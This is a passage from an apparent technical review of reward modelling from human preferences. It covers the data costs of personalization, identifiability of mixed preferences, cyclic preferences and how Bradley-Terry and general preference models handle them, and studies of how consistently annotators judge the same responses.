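A user who differs from the average by 20 points needs only seven comparisons. At 10 points it takes more than 25, at 5 points more than 100, and at 2 points more than 625. Personalization may never be worthwhile for someone whose tastes are close to the average.

Slips, the random errors described in the first view, mean that personalization needs even more data. With a flip rate of 20%, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 6 in the recorded data, and the break-even point rises from 25 comparisons to about 69. A pooled model can average out slips over everyone's labels, but a separate model for each user has only that person's labels to average over.

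Sharing part of the model reduces the cost. Park and colleagues write a user's reward as the inner product of a shared representation of the text and a personal vector of k numbers. With N users who each make n comparisons, the margin of error in their method contains, apart from constants and logarithms, the two terms

kC/(Nn) + k/n,

where C measures how complex the shared representation is. Everyone's comparisons help to learn the representation, so more users reduce kC/(Nn). Only a user's own comparisons help to learn their personal vector, so k/n stays the same however many other people take part. With k = 5 and n = 50 it is 0.1, and halving it takes another 50 comparisons from that user. The analysis assumes that every true reward has this form and that users differ enough to reveal every dimension of the representation.

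As a compromise, Park and colleagues also consider sorting users into clusters and training one model for each cluster. A cluster provides more data than a single user, but its model is biased for members who differ from the rest.

Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that training with only a user-specific loss can reduce accuracy even when each user provides a lot of data. They trained on the ten most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries, who had made 23,292 comparisons, or about 2,300 each. With the user-specific loss alone, their embedding model was 58.59% accurate for these annotators, compared with 60.27% for a pooled model. It was more accurate than the pooled model only when they added the shared loss. Most users provide far less data. Lee and colleagues report an average of 5.7 conversations per user in PRISM.

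### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A developer can't fit a model to each user without a record of which comparisons came from the same person, and some datasets, such as HelpSteer2, don't have one. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that if each user contributes only a single choice between two responses, developers can't in general infer the different types of annotator, however large the pool.

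They assume that every user follows the Bradley-Terry formula and that a user's score is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style. Write β for the user's list of weights and z for the score gap that these weights produce on some pair. A user with the opposite weights, −β, has a gap of −z. If half the population has β and half has −β, the share that chooses A is

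½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair of responses. The data look the same as if everyone were indifferent, or as if the population were split between some other pair of opposite tastes. No amount of data of this kind can settle which is true.

Asking users to pick the best of three responses solves the problem. Suppose the scores are 2, 0 and −2 for one half of the population and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. Under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, the halves choose the middle response 12% of the time and each of the others 44% of the time. Indifferent users would choose each response a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from work in econometrics, and it holds under four conditions:

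- Users choose among at least three responses.
- The features of the responses vary enough in every direction, including around zero.
- A user's tastes have no connection with which prompts and responses they see.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough that the averages of their powers don't grow too fast, which holds for most common distributions.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Their algorithm guesses each user's personality, trains a language model for each personality, and repeats both steps. Accuracy for the two opposite personalities was 51.5% and 55.0% when users chose between two options, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. Training on the true personalities with ample data gave 76.0% and 77.3%, so the third option, which makes the personalities recoverable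 in theory, closed only part of the gap.

The impossibility also disappears if the dataset links many comparisons to each user. A user's weights then follow from their choice probabilities, as long as the pairs differ in enough ways to separate the features. The number of comparisons per user must grow with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of features.

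Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences needs a qualification. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a population with exactly two types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. They prove that, with at least five responses, the shares for all pairs determine both sets of scores and the size of each type, except in special cases that together have measure zero, so randomly picked scores would almost never be one of them. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. Five responses form ten pairs, and there are nine unknowns: four score gaps for each type and the proportion between the types. Four responses form only six pairs, with seven unknowns.

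Statisticians call this generic identifiability, and *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) contrasts it with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. An even split between exact opposites is one of the exceptions, so the two results are compatible. But the exceptions are rare only when the number of types is small and known. Suppose 10% of a varied population has tastes β and another 10% has −β. Replacing all of them with indifferent people would leave every pairwise share the same. A population with a wide spread of tastes will contain many such opposites, and we can't tell how many from the pooled shares. Zhang and colleagues also assume exact shares for every pair, while preference datasets often have only a few labels per pair.

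Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split in the pooled votes on a single pair could come from people who all waver, from two camps that never waver, or from people with no preference who had to choose because the form offered no tie. Developers should average out the wavering, personalize for the camps, and ask the people with no preference for more information or let them abstain.

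Repeated questions separate the camps from the rest. Saravanan and colleagues prove a result that, in the notation used above, is

(disagreement between different people) − (disagreement of a person with themselves) = 2 × (variance of p_u across users).

Suppose half the people in a large population pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. Two people chosen at random disagree 50% of the time, and one person asked twice disagrees with themselves 18% of the time. The difference, 0.32, is twice the variance that personalization could remove, 0.16. If everyone picks A 70% of the time, both rates are 42% and personalization has nothing to remove. Developers can therefore find out whether personalization could help on a given pair, before building a personalized model, by asking some annotators the same question twice and comparing the two rates.

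Asking annotators the same question twice doesn't separate wavering from non-attitudes unless they can also call a tie or abstain. With both repeats and abstentions, Saravanan and colleagues can measure all three components, though they checked their results only on synthetic data. The formula for repeats also assumes that a person's two answers are related only through that person's taste. If people repeat an answer they remember, the case for personalization will look stronger than it is.

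A large difference between the two rates shows that people differ persistently, but it doesn't show whether the cause is taste or a lasting misunderstanding of the instructions. Even if a person always gives the same answer to each pair, a personal score may not fit their choices, because those choices can form a cycle in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

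## The third view: one person's preferences may not fit any single score

Both earlier views assume that each person's judgments follow a score, whether people report it with errors or it differs from person to person. On the third view, one person's judgments may not follow any score, even after developers have averaged out the errors and know who is judging. This could happen because the person has settled standards that produce a cycle when combined, or because they have no settled preference until someone asks them for one.

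### A cycle from three settled criteria

Kenneth May wrote about cyclic preferences in individuals in 1954 and Amos Tversky in 1969, and papers on reward models still cite Tversky for the idea. Suppose one person judges responses by three criteria and ranks A, B and C on each:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

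A person might judge responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and choose whichever of two responses does better on more of these criteria. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. This person's rankings on the three criteria match those of the three annotators whose majority preference formed a cycle. The person makes no mistakes and would give the same three answers every time.

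No scores can match these answers. For any scores at all,

( r(A) − r(B) ) + ( r(B) − r(C) ) + ( r(C) − r(A) ) = 0,

because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Matching the person's choices would require all three gaps to be positive, and three positive numbers can't add up to zero. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another way of turning scores into probabilities wouldn't help.

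Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, cycles are also the only obstacle to a single score. They require only that the score be higher for whichever of two responses wins more than half the time, which is a much weaker condition than the Bradley-Terry formula. Such a score can be built by starting from any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current one. Without a cycle, this must stop at a response that nothing beats. That response gets the top score and is set aside, and the process repeats with the rest.

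They also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Researchers looking for cycles therefore only need to check triples.

Liu and colleagues prove that when three or more annotators draw their rankings at random, the chance that the majority preferences contain a cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. The mathematics is the same if the voters are one person's criteria instead of a group of people. There are 6³ = 216 ways to rank three responses on three criteria, and 12 of them produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is one in 18 if the criteria are unrelated. Someone who compares a large set of responses this way is almost sure to have a cycle somewhere, though 17 in 18 triples will still fit a ranking.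 Cycles are rarer when criteria are related, and real criteria often are, since a careless answer may be both inaccurate and badly organized. Many preference datasets also have only two responses for each prompt, so they can't contain a cycle even if the annotators would produce one when comparing more responses.

### What a Bradley-Terry model does with the cycle

If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the answers of the person with three criteria, the resulting scores depend on how often each comparison appears in the data.

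| Recorded comparisons | Fitted ranking | Largest score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair once | All equal | 0 |
| "A over B" three times, the others once | A, C, B | A above B by 1.28 |
| "B over C" three times, the others once | B, A, C | B above C by 1.28 |
| "C over A" three times, the others once | C, B, A | C above A by 1.28 |

With each pair recorded once, the three gaps must average zero. Because the loss curves upward, unequal gaps would raise it more on the pairs the model gets wrong than they would lower it on the others. The best fit is therefore a gap of zero for every pair, with a mean loss of 0.69. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for someone who tossed a coin each time.

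In the second row, let g be the gap between A and B. By symmetry, C lies halfway between them, so the total loss is

−3 ln σ(g) − 2 ln σ(−g/2).

This is smallest where 3σ(−g) = σ(g/2), which gives g ≈ 1.28. The model then predicts that the person chooses A over B 78% of the time, and B over C and C over A 35% of the time each, although they actually make all three choices every time.

A scores higher than B in only one of the second and third rows, although the person's answers are the same in both and only the sampling differs. Collecting a hundred times as much data in the same proportions would not change either fit. Under the first view, by contrast, the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Their true score gaps then minimize the expected loss on every pair at once, so recording one pair more often only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

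Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model implicitly compares each response with the other responses in its training data. The fitted scores therefore depend on which language model wrote those responses. When a developer collects new comparisons of responses from an updated model, this changes how often different kinds of responses are compared with each other. If preferences are cyclic, that change alone can reverse a ranking.

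### Preferences formed while answering

Ghafouri and colleagues base the psychological case for the third view on about sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion to report. Later survey researchers suggested that people give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that adding a "don't know" option changes the results considerably.

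In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people's ratings contradict their choices. If ratings and choices both came from one stored value, with or without some error, they would measure the same thing. Reversals suggest that the form of the question affects which considerations people use.

In 1995 Slovic described this more broadly as the construction of preference. On his account, people put a judgment together when they need one, from whatever seems relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. The political scientist John Zaller had similarly argued in 1992 that people hold many considerations on an issue, some of which conflict, and form the opinions they give from whichever ones happen to be on their mind.

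Switching between criteria can also lead to a cycle. Suppose the person with three criteria judges each comparison by whichever one comes to mind, with equal probability, instead of counting how many favor each response. They pick A over B when they think of accuracy or tone, so two times in three. They also pick B over C and C over A two times in three. Each answer follows a consistent ranking, but their more frequent choices form a cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair gives all three responses the same score.

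It's uncertain how far the survey research applies to annotators. Comparing two responses is more concrete than giving an opinion on a distant political question. Ghafouri and colleagues expect trouble mainly with judgments about values, such as whether a response is politically neutral, harmful or emotionally supportive.

### Four kinds of answer, and what to do with each

They sort annotators' answers into four categories according to how much each one reveals about what the annotator values.

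| Category | What lies behind the answer | Information about values | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | None | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever is salient | Weak | Improve the question and interpret with care |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as confusion or careless reading | None | Fix the task or screen annotators |
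| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Strongest | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

PRISM has examples of all of these. They class the three very different ratings that one annotator gave a stock greeting as a non-attitude, because a greeting offers almost nothing to have a preference about. Another annotator rated the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and at 54. They class this as a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator had in mind. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a response that just repeated the prompt, probably because the annotator hadn't read it properly the first time.

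Each category calls for a different test. Researchers can find non-attitudes by repeating a question in a later session, and constructed preferences by rewording it without changing its meaning. Changing the order of the responses can show whether annotators are settling for the first acceptable one. None of these tests detects an annotator who consistently misunderstands the task. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items. The remedy is then to clarify the question, whereas a personalized model would learn the misunderstanding as if it were a preference.

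Ghafouri and colleagues say that the first two categories overlap strongly, and they separate them by whether the content gives someone a plausible basis for a preference. So the researcher's opinion of the content decides the category, and two annotators who waver by the same amount can end up in different ones. But an annotator might care whether a greeting sounds warm, or have no view about Kanye West.

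Their main claim is that one should check whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine or personalize them. For example, suppose a user who doesn't care about length judges ten pairs of long and short responses by tossing a coin. There is a 34% chance that at least seven choices favour the same length. From so little data, a personalized reward model could learn a preference for long or short answers that the user doesn't have.

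Developers can test whether a personalized model predicts a user's later choices better than a pooled model does. This guards against treating random answers as preferences, because nobody can predict the later choices of someone who answers at random. But a stable misunderstanding, or a habit of picking the longer response without reading it, also makes later choices predictable, so a model that learned either one could pass. Predictive tests therefore cover only part of what the four categories are for, and the rest needs different questions. Asking every annotator everything several times could be too expensive, but repeating a small set of items would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting answers in this way produces better reward models.

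### Models that predict the choice directly

If a person's preferences form a cycle, developers can stop giving each response its own score. Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model on recorded choices, as they would any classifier. It takes the prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person chooses the first. For the person with three criteria, the model can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because its predictions don't have to fit a ranking. Recording one pair more often doesn't change the correct prediction for another pair.

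Without scores, there may be no best response to train the language model towards. Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two language models, each trying to give the response that people prefer. They look for a policy, meaning a rule for how often to give each response, that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the smallest value of P(π beats π′) over all opponents π′.

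This is the game's Nash equilibrium. When preferences form a cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C. The equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. Against an opponent who always gives A, this policy ties when it gives A, loses when it gives B and wins when it gives C, so it wins half the time on average if a tie counts as half a win. The same holds against any other opponent.

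Mixing is easier to justify for a group than for an individual. Munos and colleagues argue that when several kinds of people each favour a different response, a mixture reflects their diversity better than a single response does. But if one person's preferences form a cycle, they will always prefer some other response to the one they receive. Mixing prevents another policy from consistently beating this one, but it doesn't determine which response is best for that person.

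Some cycles don't matter for this purpose, because a person who can't rank three answers may still prefer a fourth to all of them. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium always gives the response that beats every other one, if such a response exists. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them between 51% and 53% of the time, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth.

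Preference models also have a practical cost. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, while a reward model needs only 100 scores. Predictions can also change when the two responses swap places in the input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed the general preference model to avoid both problems. It gives each response a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version there are two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds of choosing A over B are

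s(A over B) = a_A · b_B − b_A · a_B.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the two predictions always add up to 100%. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a_A − a_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the score. If b can vary, the model can also represent a cycle. For example, if responses A, B and C are arrows one unit long, spaced evenly around the centre of a clock face, each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Doubling the arrows' length raises this to 97%.

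Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cyclic comparisons. It predicted 100% of the choices in each, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. They describe the Bradley-Terry results as close to guessing, but no model based on scores could exceed 66.7%, because any ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle.

These cycles also didn't come from people. The researchers started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with AI-generated ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses where switching between qualities produced a cycle, such as comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness. They then used these comparisons as the preferences for the model to predict. The perfect result shows that the model can represent cycles, as the formula implies, but it doesn't show whether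 a person judging the responses as a whole would produce one.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The general preference model has trouble representing a cycle together with a clear favourite, meaning a response that beats every response in the cycle. With two numbers per response, one response beats another only if the other lies less than half a turn ahead of it on the clock face. Responses that form a cycle are spread around the whole face, so they can't all lie within the half-turn ahead of any one response. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer lists of numbers make such a favourite possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed length there are cycles that can't have one.

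Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where c has the same form as the general preference model. A favourite can simply receive a high score, whatever the other responses do. The idea comes from a result in game theory, which splits any set of log-odds into a ranking and a remainder that averages to zero for each response.

Suppose someone's log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and only 1 for A over C. Given the first two, a Bradley-Terry model would need 4 for the last pair. Averaging each response's log-odds against all three responses, with zero for the comparison with itself, gives scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The differences between these scores give log-odds of 1, 1 and 2 for the same three pairs. Subtracting these from the original log-odds leaves 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A, which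 is a pure cycle. In every pair, though, this person leans towards the response ranked higher in the order A, B, C, so a search for cycles in their preferences would miss this departure from the model.

Huang and colleagues trained both models on synthetic data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. Both models learned to recognize the favourite first and then learned the cycle, but the hybrid model learned the favourite sooner and reached a higher final accuracy. The researchers also trained models on an ordinary preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick out good responses from sets of four. With the small model Gemma-2B-it, accuracy was 55.9% for Bradley-Terry, 56.4% for the better general preference model and 57.6% for the better hybrid. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%, respectively.

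These gains are too small to show that human preferences contain cycles. Telling good responses from bad ones doesn't require a cycle, and a more flexible model may do better for other reasons. In one version with the larger model, removing the limit on the length of the arrows raised accuracy by 0.6 points, most of the hybrid's advantage over Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues also found that the cyclic part didn't average to zero as their theory requires, and they say it may be capturing some of the ranking. Its size therefore doesn't reliably measure how cyclic the annotators' preferences were.

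All of these models solve the structural problem but not the psychological one, because they can represent any pattern of choices, including one with no preference behind it. If an annotator with no opinion picks the longer response 70% of the time because it looks more thorough at a glance, a preference model will learn that 70% rate. If the annotator tosses a coin for each pair, the answers will sometimes form a cycle, and a flexible model can fit that cycle exactly. A Bradley-Terry model can't, because it assumes a ranking, and this assumption gives some protection against noise. If a person's answer depends on which criterion they were thinking of, a preference model given only the prompt and the two responses can learn the average over criteria but can't predict which one will apply.

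### Whether individuals really have cyclic preferences

Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator has a strict ranking of the responses, which rules out cycles. They say that a cycle would make it impossible to align a model with even one person, but that isn't evidence that people have such rankings. They make the assumption because it strengthens their result that groups can have cyclic preferences even when every member is consistent, and they remark elsewhere that people usually aren't perfectly rational. Munos and colleagues describe whether individuals have intransitive preferences as a long-standing research question and don't take a side. Their case for preference models requires only that groups have cyclic preferences, so it doesn't support the claim that individuals contradict themselves.

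Michel Regenwetter and colleagues raised a more serious objection from psychology in 2011, arguing that much of the evidence for intransitive individuals is random variation among transitive rankings. On this account, each answer a person gives follows a consistent ranking, but the ranking can change between answers. The person who judges by whichever criterion comes to mind is an example. If they judge each of the three pairs once and pick a criterion afresh each time, their answers will form a cycle a third of the time, even though every ranking they use is consistent.

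There is a way to tell this person from one who is cyclic in a stronger sense. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If someone draws a ranking at random for each answer, always with the same probabilities, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The person who uses one criterion at a time chooses each of these two-thirds of the time, for a total of exactly 2. Someone who counts criteria, and makes a mistake 10% of the time, chooses each of them 90% of the time, for a total of 2.7. With twenty judgments of each pair, the first person would follow the cycle in about 40 of 60 answers, give or take 4, and the second in about 54. A weaker cycle, with 75% for each pair and a total of 2.25, is much harder to detect. Researchers would need around 40 judgments of each pair before the excess over 2 reached twice the sampling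 error.

Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right that most people are consistent at any one moment, a reward model may not be able to fit the choices a person makes at different moments with a single set of scores. The person who uses one criterion at a time satisfies the inequality, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair predicts a 50% chance of choices that the person makes two times in three.

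## How often people contradict themselves when judging model responses

Few studies have asked the same person to judge the same responses twice. Most of those collected ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between responses. The results range from frequent reversals to almost none, partly because the studies measured different things.

### The same comparison, three days later

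The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to the data that reward models learn from. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history, along with a profile of themselves and a list of recent events. For each question, a language model wrote one response using nine retrieved facts about the participant and another without them. The researchers kept the 15 pairs per person in which the facts had made the most difference. They asked participants to judge each pair only by which response they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

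Ten of the participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of the pairs, which is the 68.0% agreement mentioned earlier.

This figure doesn't directly give the accuracy ceiling, which is the highest share of a person's single choices that even a perfect predictor could get right. But it does limit where the ceiling can be. For a given pair, let c be the probability of the choice the person makes more often, so c lies between one half and 1. The best predictor always names that choice and is right with probability c. As in the earlier examples, two independent answers match with probability

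a = c² + (1 − c)².

Subtracting this from c gives

c − a = (1 − c)(2c − 1).

Neither factor can be negative, so the ceiling on each pair is at least as high as the agreement rate. The ceiling and the agreement rate are equal only when the person is certain (c = 1) or chooses at random (c = 1/2). The average ceiling is therefore at least 68%.

For the upper limit, solve the first equation for c:

c = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

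As a rises, c rises more and more slowly, so for a fixed average a, the average c is highest when every pair has the same a. If a = 0.68 for every pair, c = (1 + √0.36)/2 = 0.80. The ceiling is therefore between 68% and 80%, depending on whether the inconsistency is concentrated in some pairs or spread evenly across all of them. The same calculation gives separate ranges for strong and slight preferences.

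| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74% to 85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59% to 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68% to 80% |

The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which they describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But the retest rate is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, because a retest compares two answers that can each vary, while a predictor that always names the person's usual choice has to match only one. The model's accuracy could still rise by as much as 12 percentage points.

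These figures are all imprecise. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 79% for the agreement rate, which implies a ceiling between 57% and 88%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the comparisons came from only ten people. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

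Some of the 24 mismatches may be ties rather than reversals. All 75 first answers favoured one response, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time, and the researchers counted agreement only when a participant preferred the same response in both sessions. In the main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If the second answers had the same share, about 13 of the mismatches were ties and only 11 were reversals, which would mean people reversed themselves in about a seventh of cases rather than a third. Agreement among the pairs without ties would be 51 of 62, or 82%, with a ceiling between 82% and 90%.

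The calculation also assumes that the two answers are independent and that the person's preferences stayed the same in between. If participants remembered their first answers and repeated them, 68% overstates their consistency and the ceiling could be lower. If some participants' preferences changed over the three days, a model could exceed the ceiling when predicting their choices on a single day. The retest left out pairs that participants had first judged about the same. These are probably the closest pairs, so agreement over all pairs may be lower.

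Participants judged responses to their own questions, so the study can't show how often two people disagree about the same pair of responses. It therefore can't be used to compare people's disagreement with others to their disagreement with themselves, which is the comparison Saravanan and colleagues proposed.

### Ratings of the same or similar text

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets of ratings. They used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, about one standard deviation of an annotator's usual shifts.

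| Dataset | Similar pairs | At least 15 points apart | Median annotator's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

In PRISM, the median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of their similar pairs, but the rate across all these pairs was a fifth. This is possible if a few annotators contributed many similar pairs and rated them consistently. Other figures are harder to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues put the average gap in PRISM at 23.7 points. Since four fifths of the pairs were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to differ by at least 59 points on average. Their detailed breakdown of PluriHarms implies that about 55% of its pairs differed by more than 15 points, but their overall count gives 35.7%. The percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

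The PluriHarms figure also includes differences that annotators were right to make. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these one prompt was meant to be more harmful. On the three pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 70.8% of ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 apart. In a small additional survey with minor wording changes, about 13% of participants rated equivalent content inconsistently.

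Even on equivalent prompts, a large gap between ratings can have more than one cause. The two reactor prompts that one annotator rated 100 and 0 are requests to do much the same thing, but the first mentions ignoring alarms, while the second talks about maximizing power output by adjusting boron levels. Someone who knows little about reactors might not have recognized the second request as dangerous. If so, the annotator misunderstood the prompt and could have held the same view of sabotage throughout.

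PRISM allows a cleaner test because some annotators rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35. The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 is the most extreme example. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't fully settled. In that last case, an annotator gave 63 and then 85 to a response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

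The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes and the 2% classed as genuine preferences don't show how common either is among annotations in general. A base rate would also have to count the repeated exchanges that people rated consistently. The 25 non-attitudes are 3.7% of all 683 similar pairs, but that isn't a base rate either, because the researchers classified only exact repeats.

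An annotator's ratings can also change without changing which response they prefer. Suppose an annotator scores responses A and B at 60 and 40 on Monday, then at 80 and 60 on Thursday. Both ratings have moved by 20 points, so both count as inconsistent, but the annotator still prefers A by the same margin. Training a reward model on these choices would therefore introduce no contradiction. But if the scores start at 60 and 58, a three-point shift in one of them can reverse the choice.

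For the four PluriHarms pairs that differ in meaning, annotators scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the more harmful one in 7.9% of 392 observations. Such clear reversals were much less common than large gaps, but these prompts were designed to differ in harmfulness, and many pairs of responses are closer in quality.

### Inconsistent annotators and lower harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent PluriHarms annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, whereas purely random error should push ratings up about as often as down. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6%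 of prompts.

They take this as evidence that inconsistency goes with more permissive judgments, but the limits of the scale could produce some of this pattern. An annotator who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to vary. Suppose an annotator's impression of a prompt varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the impressions centre on 50, two ratings of that prompt will be at least 15 points apart 48% of the time. If they centre on 100 and ratings are capped there, the figure falls to 22%, even though the annotator's impressions vary just as much.

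Ratings near zero would have the same advantage, so this explanation works only if most ratings lie in the upper half of the scale. Researchers could test it by comparing annotators with the same average rating, or by counting how often people reverse the order of two prompts instead of measuring the gap in points.

The flipped verdicts show that it matters whose ratings are counted, but not that filtering makes the verdicts better. Someone who rates a borderline prompt 40 one day and 60 the next may hold a moderate view, and filtering removes that view along with the noise. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so only flips beyond the number expected from random removal could be due to the link between inconsistency and low ratings.

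### Ratings against choices

An earlier study by Bansal and colleagues is sometimes cited for the claim that people contradict themselves more than half the time. They collected ratings and direct choices for 500 pairs of responses and found that the two disagreed for most pairs. Their text gives the rate for humans as 58%, but their table shows 59.4%, and 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5, the language model they also tested.

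In most of the human mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45.0% of the comparisons, while the two methods produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. Ties were common partly because both responses came from the same small model, Alpaca-7B, and annotators gave most of them high scores. When both methods produced a winner, the winner was the same about two-thirds of the time.

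Thirteen people gave the ratings and a separate group of 13 made the choices, so the mismatches did not come from individuals contradicting themselves. The researchers combined three people's answers for each method.

The study contains a rough check on how much of the mismatch comes from ordinary disagreement between people. When everyone made direct choices, one annotator agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the ratings against the choices in the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. So the ratings matched the choices about as well as one person's choices matched other people's. The check isn't exact, because the ratings and the choices each combined three answers, which should reduce noise and raise agreement. Asking for ratings instead of choices may still have had some effect, but the 59.4%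 mismatch doesn't measure that effect.

GPT-3.5 both rated the responses and chose between them, so its answers can be compared within a single judge. Its ratings and choices favoured opposite responses in 8.9% of about 42,000 comparisons, and in another 49.1% only one method produced a tie. The form of the question can evidently change one judge's answer, but this judge was a language model. To measure the effect in people, researchers would need the same annotators to do both tasks, and to repeat each one to see how much their answers vary when the method stays the same.

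### Evidence of greater stability

People were much more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and later in meaning and form separately. After a substantial delay, they rated some of the pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Out of 24 repeats for each kind of rating, annotators gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No score changed by more than one point.

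Preferences this steady would never reverse on a five-point scale, because a one-point move can turn "A slightly better" into "about the same" but not into "B slightly better". But in the memory study, 12 of the 46 strong preferences didn't stay on the same side. Each of those answers moved at least two points, since even going from a strong preference to a tie is a two-point move.

When annotators rated a pair again, they were always within one point of their own earlier rating, while two annotators rating the same pair were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the kind of similarity. This fits the second view, in which people differ from one another but are fairly consistent themselves. But judging similarity is different from stating a preference. Two people can agree that one response is a bulleted list and the other an essay without either knowing which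 they would rather read. There were also just 24 repeat ratings for each kind of similarity, so larger shifts may occur but be too uncommon to have shown up.

Ratings of images were less steady in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study of how disability communities want image generators to portray them. One community's representative rated some images again after six months. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large differences count more than small ones. Most changes were by a single point on a five-point scale. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that the rater had become more or less sensitive to particular errors, rather than that the images were ambiguous. One rater is little evidence about people in general, but the result shows that someone who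 knows a subject well can still change how strictly they judge it.

### Cycles in human labels

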